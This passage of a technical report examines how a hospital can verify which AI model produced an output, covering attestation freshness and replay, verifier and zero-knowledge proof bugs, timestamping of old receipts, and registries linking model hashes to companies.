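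Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so a second version doesn't use one. After a change, the circuit stores the challenge from the next attestation request. If the device still holds Monday's challenge on Friday, and Monday's answer was correct, nobody has changed the program since Monday's answer. The device has to authenticate the verifier's requests, because otherwise malware could hide a change by sending Monday's challenge again.

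De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues prove that both versions are secure in the game, provided that the underlying attestation scheme is secure and the circuit satisfies a few stated rules. They used an automated checker to confirm that their circuit designs do. The prototype ran on the design of the MSP430, a microcontroller with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, and added less than 5% to its logic. It can also save time, because a device whose program hasn't changed needs to attest to only the 32-byte record. The proofs don't cover physical hardware tampering. They also cover only program memory, so the circuit doesn't record an attack that misuses the approved program by sending it malicious data.

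### What would carry over to a GPU server

The definition applies to a machine of any size, and so does the principle that hardware should keep a record which software can't rewrite. But simply making the circuit larger would leave it nearly useless on a server. An MSP430 like the prototype's runs code only from program memory, which seldom changes, so every write there deserves attention. A server writes to its memory constantly and keeps code and data side by side. Much of the software that serves AI models is in Python, and the processor handles a Python program as data. The circuit would therefore always record the last change as a moment ago.

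The weights are a more promising target, because they fill a fixed region of memory that nothing needs to alter while the model is answering. If a GPU's attestation report included the time of the last write to that region, the hospital could establish that the weights in use at 14:02 were the ones the software hashed on 1 December. This would expose an intruder who replaced the weights through a server's own update function, but not one who changed only the summary after M had written it. The idea is extrapolated from a microcontroller, and only the GPU's maker could build such a feature.

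In the meantime, software can partly close the gap. *PS-UIE* proposes controlling which programs may run inside a confidential virtual machine and producing evidence that the controls were active. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for the trusted execution environment in Arm processors, rehashes the unchanging parts of long-running programs after a set interval. If a hash differs from the original, PDRIMA blocks the program's request or raises an alarm. Such software must itself remain trustworthy while the programs around it are under attack.

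A proof of inference avoids this problem because it concerns the computation that produced the summary and doesn't rely on an earlier measurement that could go out of date.

### How many outputs are exposed

Suppose that something really does re-measure the state of B's machine every *T* hours. A compromise comes at a random moment and lasts until the next measurement reveals it. The time left in the interval is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*, so on average the compromise goes undetected for *T*/2. With a measurement every 24 hours, that is 12 hours. If the machine produces ten outputs a second,

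12 × 3,600 × 10 = 432,000 outputs

on average come from a compromised machine before anybody knows. The worst case is 864,000. When the alarm finally goes off, the hospital can't tell when the trouble began, so it has to suspect everything since the last good measurement. A record of the last change would be valuable here, because the outputs from before the change would be in the clear.

The calculation is optimistic about short intrusions. If an attacker stays for one hour at a random time, a daily measurement has a 1/24 chance (about 4%) of falling within that hour. An attacker who can predict the measurement will leave beforehand, so the intrusion won't appear in the figures.

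Published designs use very different intervals. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) checks the behaviour of AI agents on supercomputers every second, and concedes that the window "is not zero". *ESAU* (2026), a scheme for large networks of small devices, notes that Keylime, a framework for checking machines through their TPMs, defaults to two seconds. It considers this too short for such networks and settles on 30 minutes to an hour. It also finds no practical standard in earlier research for choosing an interval. *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025), which concerns programs that order blockchain transactions, accepts each attestation report for four hours.

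| Interval | Used by | Mean undetected time | Outputs at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | *Attestation is All You Need* | 0.5 seconds | 5 |
| 2 seconds | Keylime, by default | 1 second | 10 |
| 30 minutes to 1 hour | *ESAU* | 15 to 30 minutes | 9,000 to 18,000 |
| 4 hours | *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers* | 2 hours | 72,000 |
| 24 hours | The example above | 12 hours | 432,000 |

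The last two columns are accurate only if each check re-measures whatever the attacker changed. The one-second system, for instance, looks for behaviour that breaks a set of rules and relies on a trustworthy kernel. An attacker who keeps within the rules or controls the kernel could stay undetected indefinitely.

If the hardware measures only the launch, attesting more often doesn't shorten the exposure. Suppose B's machine runs for 90 days between restarts and an attacker takes over at a random moment. The attack lasts 45 days on average, which is almost 39 million outputs. Even if the hospital requested a report every minute during that time, each one would have a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the correct measurement taken at launch.

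Restarting the machine every night would bring the average back to 12 hours if the attacker's changes were only in memory. But the restart would remove the attacker without revealing that there was one, so nobody would know to distrust the outputs. The attacker could return through the same flaw a minute later. B would also have to reload hundreds of gigabytes of weights every night.

Frequent attestation is still useful on such a machine because it gives the hospital the current firmware version and a chance to check whether the chip maker has revoked anything.

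### Updates and composable attestation

An update to the measured software normally requires a restart and a new measurement, so it closes the first gap for a while. The verifier needs a reference value for the new version before B installs it, and must delete the old value afterwards. If the verifier keeps both, B can return to the flawed version and still pass.

After a firmware update, an AMD chip may keep signing with the key for the old version, because AMD's service needs time to make the new certificates available. A hospital that raises its minimum version on the day of the fix will therefore reject honest operators who have already installed the fix, but if it waits, it will also accept operators who haven't. Newer reports help because they list active protections, which shows directly whether a machine has a particular fix.

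Measuring everything again is slow when only one small library has changed. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, propose attesting to a system's components separately and combining the results. For a language model, they suggest components for the execution environment, the hardware's security status, the model's weights and the software libraries. One way to combine them is a hash tree, like Tinfoil's for model weights:

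root = H( H(*h*_env ‖ *h*_hw) ‖ H(*h*_model ‖ *h*_lib) )

If B updates a library, the software recomputes three hashes and doesn't touch the weights. With 1,024 components, it would recompute eleven.

Sun and Evans also consider accumulators, which compress a set of any size into one short value, and multi-signatures, which merge many signatures into one. They describe the properties all three constructions should have, but give no measurements from a working system.

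Their rule for adding a component *C* to an attested system *S* is

A(*S* ∪ {*C*}) = A(*S*) ⊕ A({*C*})

where A is the attestation and ⊕ combines two of them. A security update has to take the old library out as well as put the new one in, and the rule covers only the addition. In a hash tree, the new library's hash can replace the old one, so the problem is easy to solve there. It is harder for an accumulator that wasn't built for deletions.

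Composable attestation can also hide the age of its parts. After the library update, the root is a minute old, but the hash of the weights beneath it may date from last month, because the method saves work by not measuring the weights again. A verifier that checks only the root's date would treat the whole system as freshly measured. Giving each component its own timestamp, which RFC 9334 allows, and its own age limit would fix this. The limit could be perhaps an hour for the serving software and a day for the weights.

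### Expiry and revocation

A verifier can put an expiry time on its attestation result, after which the hospital should stop accepting it. In the blockchain scheme with four-hour reports, the machine submits a new report when less than a fifth of the four hours remains. Approved outsiders can demand one earlier, at most about once every 30 minutes. To discourage them from flooding the machine with demands, the scheme requires a deposit, which they lose if the current report still has at least half its time left.

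Expiry limits how long a stolen key is useful, although it can't reveal a compromise. If the hospital accepts each *K* for only a day, the attacker with the laptop has to break in again the next day.

A leaked attestation key is a longer story, because several parties have to act in turn. Someone has to notice the leak, the chip maker has to revoke the certificate, the verifier has to download the new revocation list, and results that the verifier has already issued have to run out:

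exposure = detection + revocation + list refresh + remaining life of results

With invented figures of 30 days, 10 days, 1 day and 4 hours, the hospital could accept forged reports for a little over 41 days. Cutting the life of a result from four hours to four minutes would reduce the total by about 0.4%. Expiry times are the easiest of the four terms to change, which is probably why designers focus on them so much, but most of the delay comes from discovering the leak and getting the chip maker to respond. Fixing a firmware flaw also takes time, because the fix often has to pass from the chip maker through the server's manufacturer before B can install it.

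Revoking a key's certificate can also cast doubt on reports the key signed earlier. On 14 January, the chip maker revokes the certificate of a key that signed a report on 4 December. The December summary is fine if the key leaked on 10 January, but the receipt may be a forgery if the key leaked in November. The hospital needs to know when the key leaked, and often nobody does.

### What an old receipt is worth

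Hospitals keep records for many years. Suppose a patient sues in 2036 over the discharge summary, and the hospital produces its receipt to show that company A's model wrote the text. By then, somebody has extracted the chip's attestation key or broken the signature algorithm. The receipt still passes every check, but so would one that the hospital forged last week and backdated to 4 December 2026. Company A could claim in court that the receipt is forged, and the hospital couldn't disprove this with the receipt alone.

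A trusted timestamp would restore most of the receipt's value by showing that it existed before the break. The hospital sends a hash of the receipt to a timestamping authority, which adds the date and signs both. The authority never sees the summary. If the authority stamped the receipt in December 2026 and the key leaked in 2030, nobody could have forged the receipt with the leaked key.

The authority's signature will also become less secure over time, so the hospital has to renew the timestamp. In 2031, for example, it could obtain a new timestamp that uses a stronger algorithm and covers both the receipt and the first timestamp. Each renewal has to happen while the previous algorithm is still secure. If the hash function is weakening, the hospital must also hash the original documents again with a stronger one, because a new signature on an old hash doesn't fix the old hash's weakness.

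The hospital should store and timestamp the receipt together with the attestation report, the certificates, that day's revocation list, the reference value and company A's commitment. The chip maker may no longer offer a 2026 certificate for download in 2036. Proofs of inference should be stored and timestamped too. They involve no attestation key that could leak, but anyone who broke the hash function or solved the mathematical problem behind a proof system might be able to forge a proof and pass it off as an old one.

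A timestamp proves only the date. If the attacker already had the key in December 2026, the authority stamped a forgery. Someone could also persuade an authority to backdate a stamp, so a cautious hospital would use two authorities or put the hash in a public log that many people copy.

### The December 2026 findings

A timestamp helps only if it is older than the first moment a forger could have exploited the weakness. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI say that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and that the two companies won't publish exactly when they made their discoveries. Since the flaws are as old as the algorithms, someone else may have found them earlier and kept quiet. If the hospital's signatures turn out to depend on an affected algorithm, it won't know which of its old receipts were timestamped before forgery became possible.

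AMD's chips, for example, sign attestation reports with ECDSA P-384. This algorithm isn't one of NIST's post-quantum standards, so its status is unclear from the statement.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before their statement, eight companies endorsed the US government's call for a faster move, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The eight include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out much of the world's protected hardware, but not AMD, Intel or Nvidia, whose keys sign and endorse the attestation reports. These three may have their own plans to move, but the hospital's evidence depends more on their signatures than on the cloud providers'.

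B could upgrade part of the chain today by having the software in the TEE generate a post-quantum key pair and sign its receipts with that. The receipts would still be only as secure as the chip's own signature. The hospital trusts the new key only because the chip's report contains the key's hash, and the chip still signs that report with the old algorithm. A forger who could break the old algorithm could forge a report containing the hash of their own post-quantum key.

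The archive is easier to protect than the live service. The hospital can have an authority timestamp its existing receipts with a post-quantum signature now, without waiting for a chip maker. Anyone who learns to forge the old signatures next year will then be too late to add a false receipt to the 2026 records.

New algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an attack, found with the company's own AI, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but a hospital that has to keep a receipt until 2036 should still expect to renew its timestamps more than once, and at short notice.

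## Trust in the verifier

A timestamp can preserve the hospital's evidence until 2036, but somebody still has to check that evidence, and the hospital acts on what the checker reports. For an attestation report, the verifier checks the signatures, nonce and measurement and applies a policy. For a proof of inference, it runs a checking program on the proof, the prompt, the output and company A's commitment. Either way, the hospital receives a short answer, which can be wrong for several reasons:

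- The verifier's code skips a check or does it incorrectly.
- The reference values still include a version of the software with a known flaw.
- The policy is too loose. It might accept machines in debugging mode, for example.
- The verifier's staff, or a government that can give them orders, sign a "yes" for a report that failed.
- The right answer goes astray on its way to the hospital. B can't edit a signed result, but it could show the hospital last week's.

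### Where to put the verifier

| Where it runs | Who could give a false answer | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own machine | The hospital's IT staff, or an intruder | Checking software, certificates, revocation lists and reference values |
| A chip maker's service | The chip maker | The hospital's policy and the measurement of the approved software |
| An independent service | The company that runs it | The same as the hospital's own verifier |
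| A public blockchain | Nobody acting alone, if most of the network is honest | A correct checking program and a reliable way to read the chain |

Running its own verifier protects the hospital from a dishonest outside verifier, but the hospital still depends on outside data. According to Intel (2026), its online verifier, Trust Authority, checks the CPU's report itself and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Nvidia returns a signed verdict, which Intel includes in its result. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result. Trust Authority can use a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999, so in practice it would stay valid unless Nvidia revoked it.

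The chip maker could already deceive the hospital by certifying a false key, so using the chip maker's service doesn't add another party that could do this. However, the hospital then has no second organisation that might notice the chip maker's mistakes. An independent service might notice them, but it has its own signing key, which somebody might steal. It also has a reason to be lenient if B pays for it.

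A blockchain can check proofs with a smart contract, a program that each computer maintaining the chain runs for itself. No single operator can falsify the answer, and anyone can read the code. But if the code contains a mistake, the computers will all produce the same wrong answer. Large proofs, such as FlashProve's at 18.8 megabytes, would need to be compressed before a contract could check them.

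### A replay that Veraison accepted

The open-source verifier Veraison is a reference implementation of RFC 9334. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) gave it the same kind of evidence as in the earlier trial with an emulated TPM. Veraison rated a good report "affirming". It rated a report with a changed outcome, and one with a single altered byte, "contraindicated". But it also rated a replayed report "affirming", when that report should have failed, as it had with Sokolov's own simple checking program.

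Veraison creates a nonce for each session, and the machine puts it in the signed report. Veraison could accept an old report because its module for this kind of TPM evidence never compared the report's nonce with the session's. Veraison also copies the session's nonce into its own signed result, so a customer who checked the result would have found the right nonce even if the report was months old. Anyone who had recorded one good exchange could have reused it for as long as the key and the reference value stayed the same, whatever the machine was running by then.

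Sokolov then read the code of four other modules. The modules for AMD's SEV-SNP and two Arm technologies compare the nonces, so the hospital's AMD report would have been safe from this flaw. The fourth, another TPM module, doesn't compare them, although Sokolov didn't test it with a replay. Some schemes for showing a machine's location, such as DCEA, also use TPM evidence, so their verifiers need the same comparison.

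The repair adds one line of code that passes the report's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. The two nonces arrive in text encodings whose 64-character alphabets differ in two characters, so Sokolov's policy converts one encoding to the other before comparing them. With the 32-byte nonces in this experiment, comparing the text directly would have rejected about 74% of valid reports. With both changes, Veraison accepted a report in its own session and rejected an identical copy in a later one.

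Sokolov reported the gap to Veraison's maintainers on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor submitted the first part of the repair with tests for replays, and a maintainer approved it. That change doesn't include the policy, so an organisation that installs it without adding the comparison would presumably still accept replays.

Even the repaired verifier's answer is easy to misread. When it rejects a replay, it sets the overall status to "contraindicated" but still gives the machine's software a good rating in a separate entry, because the software described in the old report was fine. If the hospital's program reads only that entry, it will accept the replay.

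### False proofs that passed

Verifiers of cryptographic proofs have also accepted proofs they should have rejected. Researchers have found many of the flaws that allow this in zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. A zkVM uses one general set of equations for all programs, so developers don't have to write new ones for each.

*ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs by tampering with the prover. The tool writes a program with a known answer, alters an instruction while the program runs, and checks whether the unmodified verifier accepts the proof. It found eleven bugs in three of the systems. Eight caused crashes or the rejection of valid work, and three were soundness bugs, which let the verifier accept false statements.

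A soundness bug in RISC Zero, a production system that had already been through security audits, let its verifier accept a proof that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. The cryptography worked, and the prover had satisfied every equation the verifier checked, but one necessary equation was missing. Without it, the system did not distinguish an instruction's first input from its second, so a prover could divide 7 by 7 and present the result as the remainder of 7 divided by 5. The developers paid a $50,000 bounty, changed 43 files and moved all their clients to a new version.

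Ordinary tests miss such bugs because an honest run gives the right answer whether or not an equation is missing. Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026), in *Lie to Me*, therefore made false runs by combining parts of honest ones. They ran a program on two inputs that gave different outputs, then joined the first input to the second output, using a mixture of intermediate values from both runs. A correct system must reject the combination.

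In one case, a routine calculated a point on a curve and set a flag if the result was the point at infinity. The test program returned 42 for an ordinary point and 123 for the point at infinity. Watzinger and colleagues combined the ordinary point from one run with the flag and the output, 123, from the other. The system accepted this combination because no equation connected the flag to the point.

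Researchers found 13 bugs in four toolchains, which are sets of programs that turn code into equations and proofs. Seven affected soundness. Developers have fixed six of those, and the seventh is in a part of the Corset toolchain that has no production use. One bug in another toolchain, Noir, earned a $70,000 bounty. An older tool that tests only valid runs, given the same amount of time, found none of the soundness bugs that the false runs exposed.

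A study from November 2026 aimed its tests at unusual cases, such as division by zero. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, listed 60 rules that a zkVM has to enforce and tampered with runs at the points where each rule applied. One known bug was in OpenVM, which splits a 12-bit number into two parts. The largest such number is

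255 + 15 × 256 = 4,095

but OpenVM didn't check that the second part was below 16. A prover could use 31 instead, which turned 4,095 into 8,191.

The new tool found 25 of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, compared with five for ARGUZZ. Wen and colleagues chose the 37 themselves, so another selection might narrow the gap. They also found 14 new bugs, which the developers have patched. But their tool missed 12 of the known bugs, so a zkVM that passes its tests may well have undetected bugs.

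AI is speeding up the search for flaws. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (July 2026) described a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM. Their company's AI auditor had found it, and people had then confirmed it. The flaw let a dishonest prover forge an equation that programs using the library relied on, though OpenVM's proof system was not at fault. OpenVM has fixed the library. Attackers can run similar tools and have no reason to report what they find.

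None of these studies tested Sable or FlashProve, whose equations could also be incomplete.

### Why one soundness bug spoils every proof

Suppose that before seeing a proof, the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that B swapped the model. With a sound verifier, a dishonest B has only a negligible chance of passing, so a valid proof lowers that chance almost to zero. If B knows how to forge proofs, it passes every time, just as an honest operator does, so a valid proof leaves the chance at 5%.

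A verifier bug that lets someone forge proofs casts doubt on every proof the verifier has accepted since the bug appeared. Most may be genuine, but the hospital can't tell which. A forged proof looks like any other, and zero knowledge hides the intermediate values that would expose it. Wen and colleagues cite a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash, discovered in 2018, that could have let someone create unlimited coins when the currency was worth about $1 billion. A stolen attestation key does less damage because it belongs to one chip.

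Some bugs affect only part of a system. The flaw in OpenVM's library is irrelevant to programs that don't use that library, but RISC Zero's bug affected every instruction with three registers, and few programs could avoid those instructions.

A timestamp doesn't make the old proofs reliable, because the bug already existed when B made them. The hospital would have to ask B for new proofs from the corrected system. B can supply them only if it still has the prompt, the random seed and the same version of M.

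### The people behind a reference value

When the hospital relies on attestation, it also relies on whoever approved the reference value. A measurement is a short string of bytes, and nobody can tell from it what the software does. Somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the build has the same measurement. Until then, a match shows only that B is running the version on the list.

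Building the same source code twice often produces different files, because the build tools may insert the date or download a newer version of a library. In a reproducible build, the developers keep these details constant so that everyone gets identical bytes. The hospital, or someone it trusts, can then check that a measurement matches the source code without relying on the developers' word.

Reading the code well is harder. Venice resells access to models that run in TEEs and offers to encrypt the whole conversation. The TEE encrypts each answer with a key from the customer, but the encryption does not cover that key when it is sent to the TEE, and Venice's server rewrites the field containing it. An insider or someone who broke into the server could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported the flaw in November 2026.

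Miller counts four volunteer reviews of the same code since March that missed the flaw, one by Miller and two by Bednar. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding it, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time, so the reviewers may have shared a blind spot. Miller says reviewers usually look for ways the host could change what runs in the TEE without changing the attestation. Venice's flaw was in what travelled outside the encryption, so even a careful search of that kind could overlook it. A signed receipt would let the hospital notice if someone had altered the answer, but not if they had only read it.

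According to Miller, teemoon very nearly caught the flaws behind November's break-in at NEAR AI. It reviewed dozens of the provider's software images from July onwards. In September, it noted that only a proxy separated outside requests from the model server's administrative functions, but it missed the flaw in the proxy.

Volunteers do most of this reviewing, and Miller knows of no bug bounty that covers any of the private inference providers. Proof system developers have been paying tens of thousands of dollars for a single flaw, so a skilled reviewer has a good reason to examine proof systems first.

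Public logs make an overlooked flaw easier to deal with later. If a log keeps every approved measurement and the attestation reports from B's machines, the hospital can find out which version was running on 4 December and which summaries a newly discovered flaw might affect. A log also makes it harder for B to use a special build for one customer. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Project Oak links each program's measurement to a signed endorsement in a public log, and software on the customer's side checks it. Somebody still has to read the log. Neither a log nor a reproducible build will reveal a backdoor in the compiler, since everyone who uses that compiler gets the same bytes.

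### Checking code that comes with the evidence

Trustee, another open-source verifier, has eleven modules for different kinds of evidence. The modules run inside the verifier with full access to it, and they process data that an attacker may have written. Some also use large libraries, such as OpenSSL, that have had serious flaws. A mistake in the module for one rarely used chip could therefore let an attacker falsify the results for every chip.

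Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose "self-verifying" evidence, which names a small program that can check it. The chip maker would normally write and sign this program. Their system, TrustMee, downloads the program, hashes it and runs it in a sandbox, where it can't reach the verifier's signing key or interfere with other checks. TrustMee then adds the program's hash and the signer's public key to the signed result, so the hospital can see which code checked the report.

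The name is slightly misleading because B could send a program that approves everything, and TrustMee would run it. The hospital is safe only if its policy lists the hashes or signers it accepts. Listing signers saves work when a program changes, but B could then use an old, flawed version until its signature expires or someone revokes it.

The sandbox adds little time. Checking an AMD report took 3.67 times as long as in Trustee, but the extra time fell to under 3 milliseconds when the program could use the verifier's own cryptography. Checking Intel reports was slightly faster than in Trustee because the researchers had also replaced Intel's library with a quicker one.

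Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that TrustMee can't detect an approved program that checks evidence wrongly. If the chip maker's program didn't compare nonces, as Veraison's TPM modules didn't, TrustMee would accept replayed evidence too. The design also leaves open who decides which signers to trust. And it relies on the sandbox, whose compiler has had two known flaws that could have let a program escape.

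### Machine-checked verifiers

A mathematical proof can rule out missing equations only if it proves the right theorem. In *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, Kim (2026) studied a verifier for changes to a hash tree, a structure like the one Tinfoil uses for model weights. Each change comes with a path of hashes to the root, and one equation, the chain constraint, requires each hash on the path to feed into the next.

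Kim notes that a theorem about honestly prepared inputs would hold even for a system without this equation, because honest inputs satisfy it anyway. A computer could check that theorem and find nothing wrong, even though the verifier would accept false changes. Tests that use only valid runs have the same weakness. Kim therefore proves a stronger result that covers any input a dishonest prover might send.

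The proof assistant Isabelle checked several parts of the argument, but not the proof of the stronger result, which builds on them. That proof assumes that the equations for the hash function are correct. It also applies to an interactive version of the protocol, in which the verifier sends random numbers, so it doesn't fully cover a program that generates those numbers by hashing. AI systems drafted the paper and wrote the Isabelle code under Kim's direction. This hardly matters for the parts Isabelle checked, since it would have rejected a faulty proof, but the proofs it didn't check need careful human review.

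Few working systems have proofs that cover the whole system. FlashProve's proof covers only its protocol. Developers have formally verified only selected components of Aztec's privacy network on Ethereum, according to EconoTimes' *Aztec CEO Says Tierra Has Not Undergone Full Protocol Verification* (2026).

### Several verifiers

A second verifier can catch the first one's mistakes. Sokolov found the gap in Veraison because two programs gave different verdicts on a replay. Three verifiers let the hospital choose how many must agree. In this invented example, each one wrongly accepts 1% of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, independently of the others:

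| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1% | 2% |
| All three must accept | 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| Any two must accept | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Requiring two out of three improves both figures, but requiring all three would reject so many good summaries that staff might start to ignore the warnings.

These figures depend on the verifiers making different mistakes. Trustee and Veraison each have their own module for AMD reports, which helps the hospital because two verifiers running the same program would accept the same bad reports. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues regard the separate modules as duplicated effort, which TrustMee avoids by letting every verifier run the same program. Intel and Nvidia's joint result doesn't protect the hospital from a verifier's mistakes either, because the two companies check different chips.

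### Who verifies the verifier?

Each remedy adds another component that could be wrong, such as the sandbox, the proof assistant or the program that counts the verifiers' votes. Researchers usually end this regress with an assumption. Hochrainer and colleagues treat the verifier as the only trusted component of a zkVM, Sokolov excludes a compromised or colluding verifier, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that attackers can't compromise the verifier's machine.

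For the hospital, the regress probably ends at a computer in its own building. That computer runs a program somebody else wrote, built with a compiler nobody at the hospital has examined. Stopping there is reasonable if the main worry is that B will swap models to save money, because B doesn't control the computer and would have to find a flaw in the program. It is less reasonable for a state checking a rival's treaty compliance, since the rival could spend years looking for such a flaw or try to plant one.

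The hospital can also correct a verifier's mistake later if it keeps the evidence. A better verifier can recheck the report, the receipt and the proof at any time, although nobody can go back and measure B's machine as it was on 4 December. An organisation that had saved its TPM reports and the nonces it sent could now search them for replays that Veraison accepted. If it had saved only Veraison's results, it would find nothing wrong, because every result contains the right nonce.

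## Registries that link models and keys to organisations

No hash, fingerprint or proof contains the name of a company. Even if the hospital's verifier has no bugs, B's chip is sound and nobody has tampered with the server, the hospital knows only that weights with a certain hash produced the discharge summary. To link that hash to company A, the hospital has to look it up in a list that people compile.

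An entry in such a list, the identity registry, can be as simple as

entry = Sign(*k*_R, name ‖ *K*_A ‖ *C* ‖ start ‖ end)

where *k*_R is the registry's private key, *K*_A is company A's public key, *C* is the commitment to M, and the two dates set the period in which the entry applies. Because the entry contains *K*_A, company A can sign the commitment to each new version itself without going back to the registry. The registry's signature doesn't make the entry true.

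### Sound mathematics, wrong name

To save money, B could commit to the weights of a small open model and register the commitment as "M, released by company A". B's machine would hash the small model correctly, the hash in the receipt would match the registry's entry, and every check on the hardware and the verifier would pass.

A thief with a copy of M's weights could cause a different error by registering them in the thief's own name. M would still have written the summary, but the hospital would send its complaints to the wrong company. A registry that rejects hashes it already lists wouldn't prevent this, because the thief could get a new hash by slightly changing one weight.

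Honest organisations can also disagree about who owns a model. Company A may have built M by fine-tuning another company's model, or together with a university that believes it owns half. Timestamps show who registered first, but they don't establish who owns the model, and a thief may well register before the owner does.

Suppose that company D absorbs company A on 1 December and the registry records the merger on 20 December. The weights and the key are unchanged, so the summary of 4 December still verifies, but under the name of company A, which no longer exists. A court in 2036 would need to know both when the merger happened and when the registry recorded it. If D had bought only M, company A would still hold the key that signs M's updates until someone replaced it.

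Theft of company A's private key does more damage, because the thief can sign a commitment to any model in A's name. The hospital can't detect this, and company A can only detect it by checking the registry for entries it didn't make.

### The life of an entry

| Step | What cryptography can show | What people have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of legal identity | A recognised issuer signed a credential for the company | The company exists, and the applicant may act for it |
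| Proof of control of the key | The applicant can use the private key now | Nobody else has a copy |
| Proof of a right to the model | The applicant has the weights | The applicant owns the model or has a licence |
| Publication | Everyone sees the same entry | Somebody is watching for false ones |
| Update | The holder of the old key approved the change | The merger or sale took place |
| Revocation | Someone with authority withdrew the entry | The key leaked, and on what date |
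| Dispute | Which entries existed, and in what order | Who is right |

Proving that Company A controls the key is the most mechanical step. The company signs a fresh challenge, and the registry checks the signature with *K*_A.

The right to the model is the hardest to prove. An applicant can show that they have the weights by opening the commitment, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof, but a thief could do the same. By comparing weight matrices, as in *AWM*, the registry could find that the applicant's model descends from somebody else's. The comparison wouldn't show whether a licence allowed that, so the registry has to read contracts or wait for a court to decide.

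Anyone relying on a signed model release must still trust the signer. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sorts the claims a signer can make into three kinds: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it, or that it has some property, such as a test score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". If company A signs a false test score for a model, the signature is still valid.

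Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, separate several questions that tend to be confused when a signature is valid: who made a statement, whether anybody has changed it, whether it is enough evidence for a particular decision, and what legal consequence it has. They argue that when records conflict, the parties need an adjudicator, which is a person, institution or procedure that both sides recognise or that has legal authority. The university's claim to half of M needs an adjudicator too, because checking signatures cannot settle it.

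Registry designers must choose between two flawed ways of handling lost keys. If company A loses its only key, the registry can let A back in after inspecting its documents, but a good forger can get in the same way. If the registry accepts only keys, A stays locked out, and a thief who has the key stays in control.

### Certificate authorities and public logs

The web has dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name, such as a hospital's web address, and certifies the applicant's key for it. Browsers accept many authorities, and in general any of them can certify any site, so an attacker needs a false certificate from only one. If a browser accepts 100 authorities and each has a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate in a given year (invented figures), the chance that at least one does so is up to 10%.

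In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but missed the Google one and kept the break-in quiet. For weeks, somebody used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The fraud was discovered in late August because Google had built the genuine keys for its sites into its Chrome browser, which warned an Iranian user.

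Browser makers then removed DigiNotar's root certificate. This also invalidated the certificates of its honest customers, among them parts of the Dutch government, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month. A model registry could fail in the same way. The false entries would carry the registry's real signature, and withdrawing trust from the registry would hurt every developer listed in it.

The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, the public logs that browsers now require. Google can search the logs for certificates it never requested, but they don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate.

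How much a log helps depends on who reads it and how often. In *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) built a signing service for software packages. For each release, the service creates a new key, certifies it for the user who requested the signature, uses it to sign once and then destroys it. The service records the event in Rekor, a public log, where the entry typically appears about 12 minutes later.

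There is no long-lived signing key to steal, but an attacker can still take over an authorised user's account and have a malicious package signed. The package passes every check at first. If the organisation's monitor reads the log once an hour, the false entry can go unnoticed for up to an hour. Fotiou and colleagues therefore suggest that recipients refuse a new release until it has been in the log for a cooling-off period.

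For software users, that delay also holds up urgent security fixes. It would be less of a problem for the hospital, which has to test each new version of M before approving it anyway. The hospital could wait a week before accepting a new commitment, which would give company A time to object to one that it never signed. The wait doesn't help if A isn't watching for new commitments. It also gives little protection against an impostor who registers as "Company A Models Ltd", because a monitor that searches for A's exact name would miss the entry.

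### Naming the company

An ordinary web certificate shows who controls a domain, but the hospital may still not know which company it is dealing with. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code meant to identify a company, fund or public body. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. Issuers compare each applicant's name, address and legal form with official sources, such as a national company register.

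The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds keys to the LEI. According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, a qualified issuer gives an organisation with an LEI a credential for the organisation itself, then credentials for people in official roles. One of company A's directors could sign *C* with such a credential, and the hospital could trace the signature back to GLEIF. The hospital would then know that somebody with authority at A had vouched for *C*, but not whether A had a right to the model.

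The LEI is well established, with more than 3.1 million active codes in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026). Issuers had checked all the details of 87.9% of LEIs against public official sources. The other 12% may still be correct, but each has some details that lack that confirmation.

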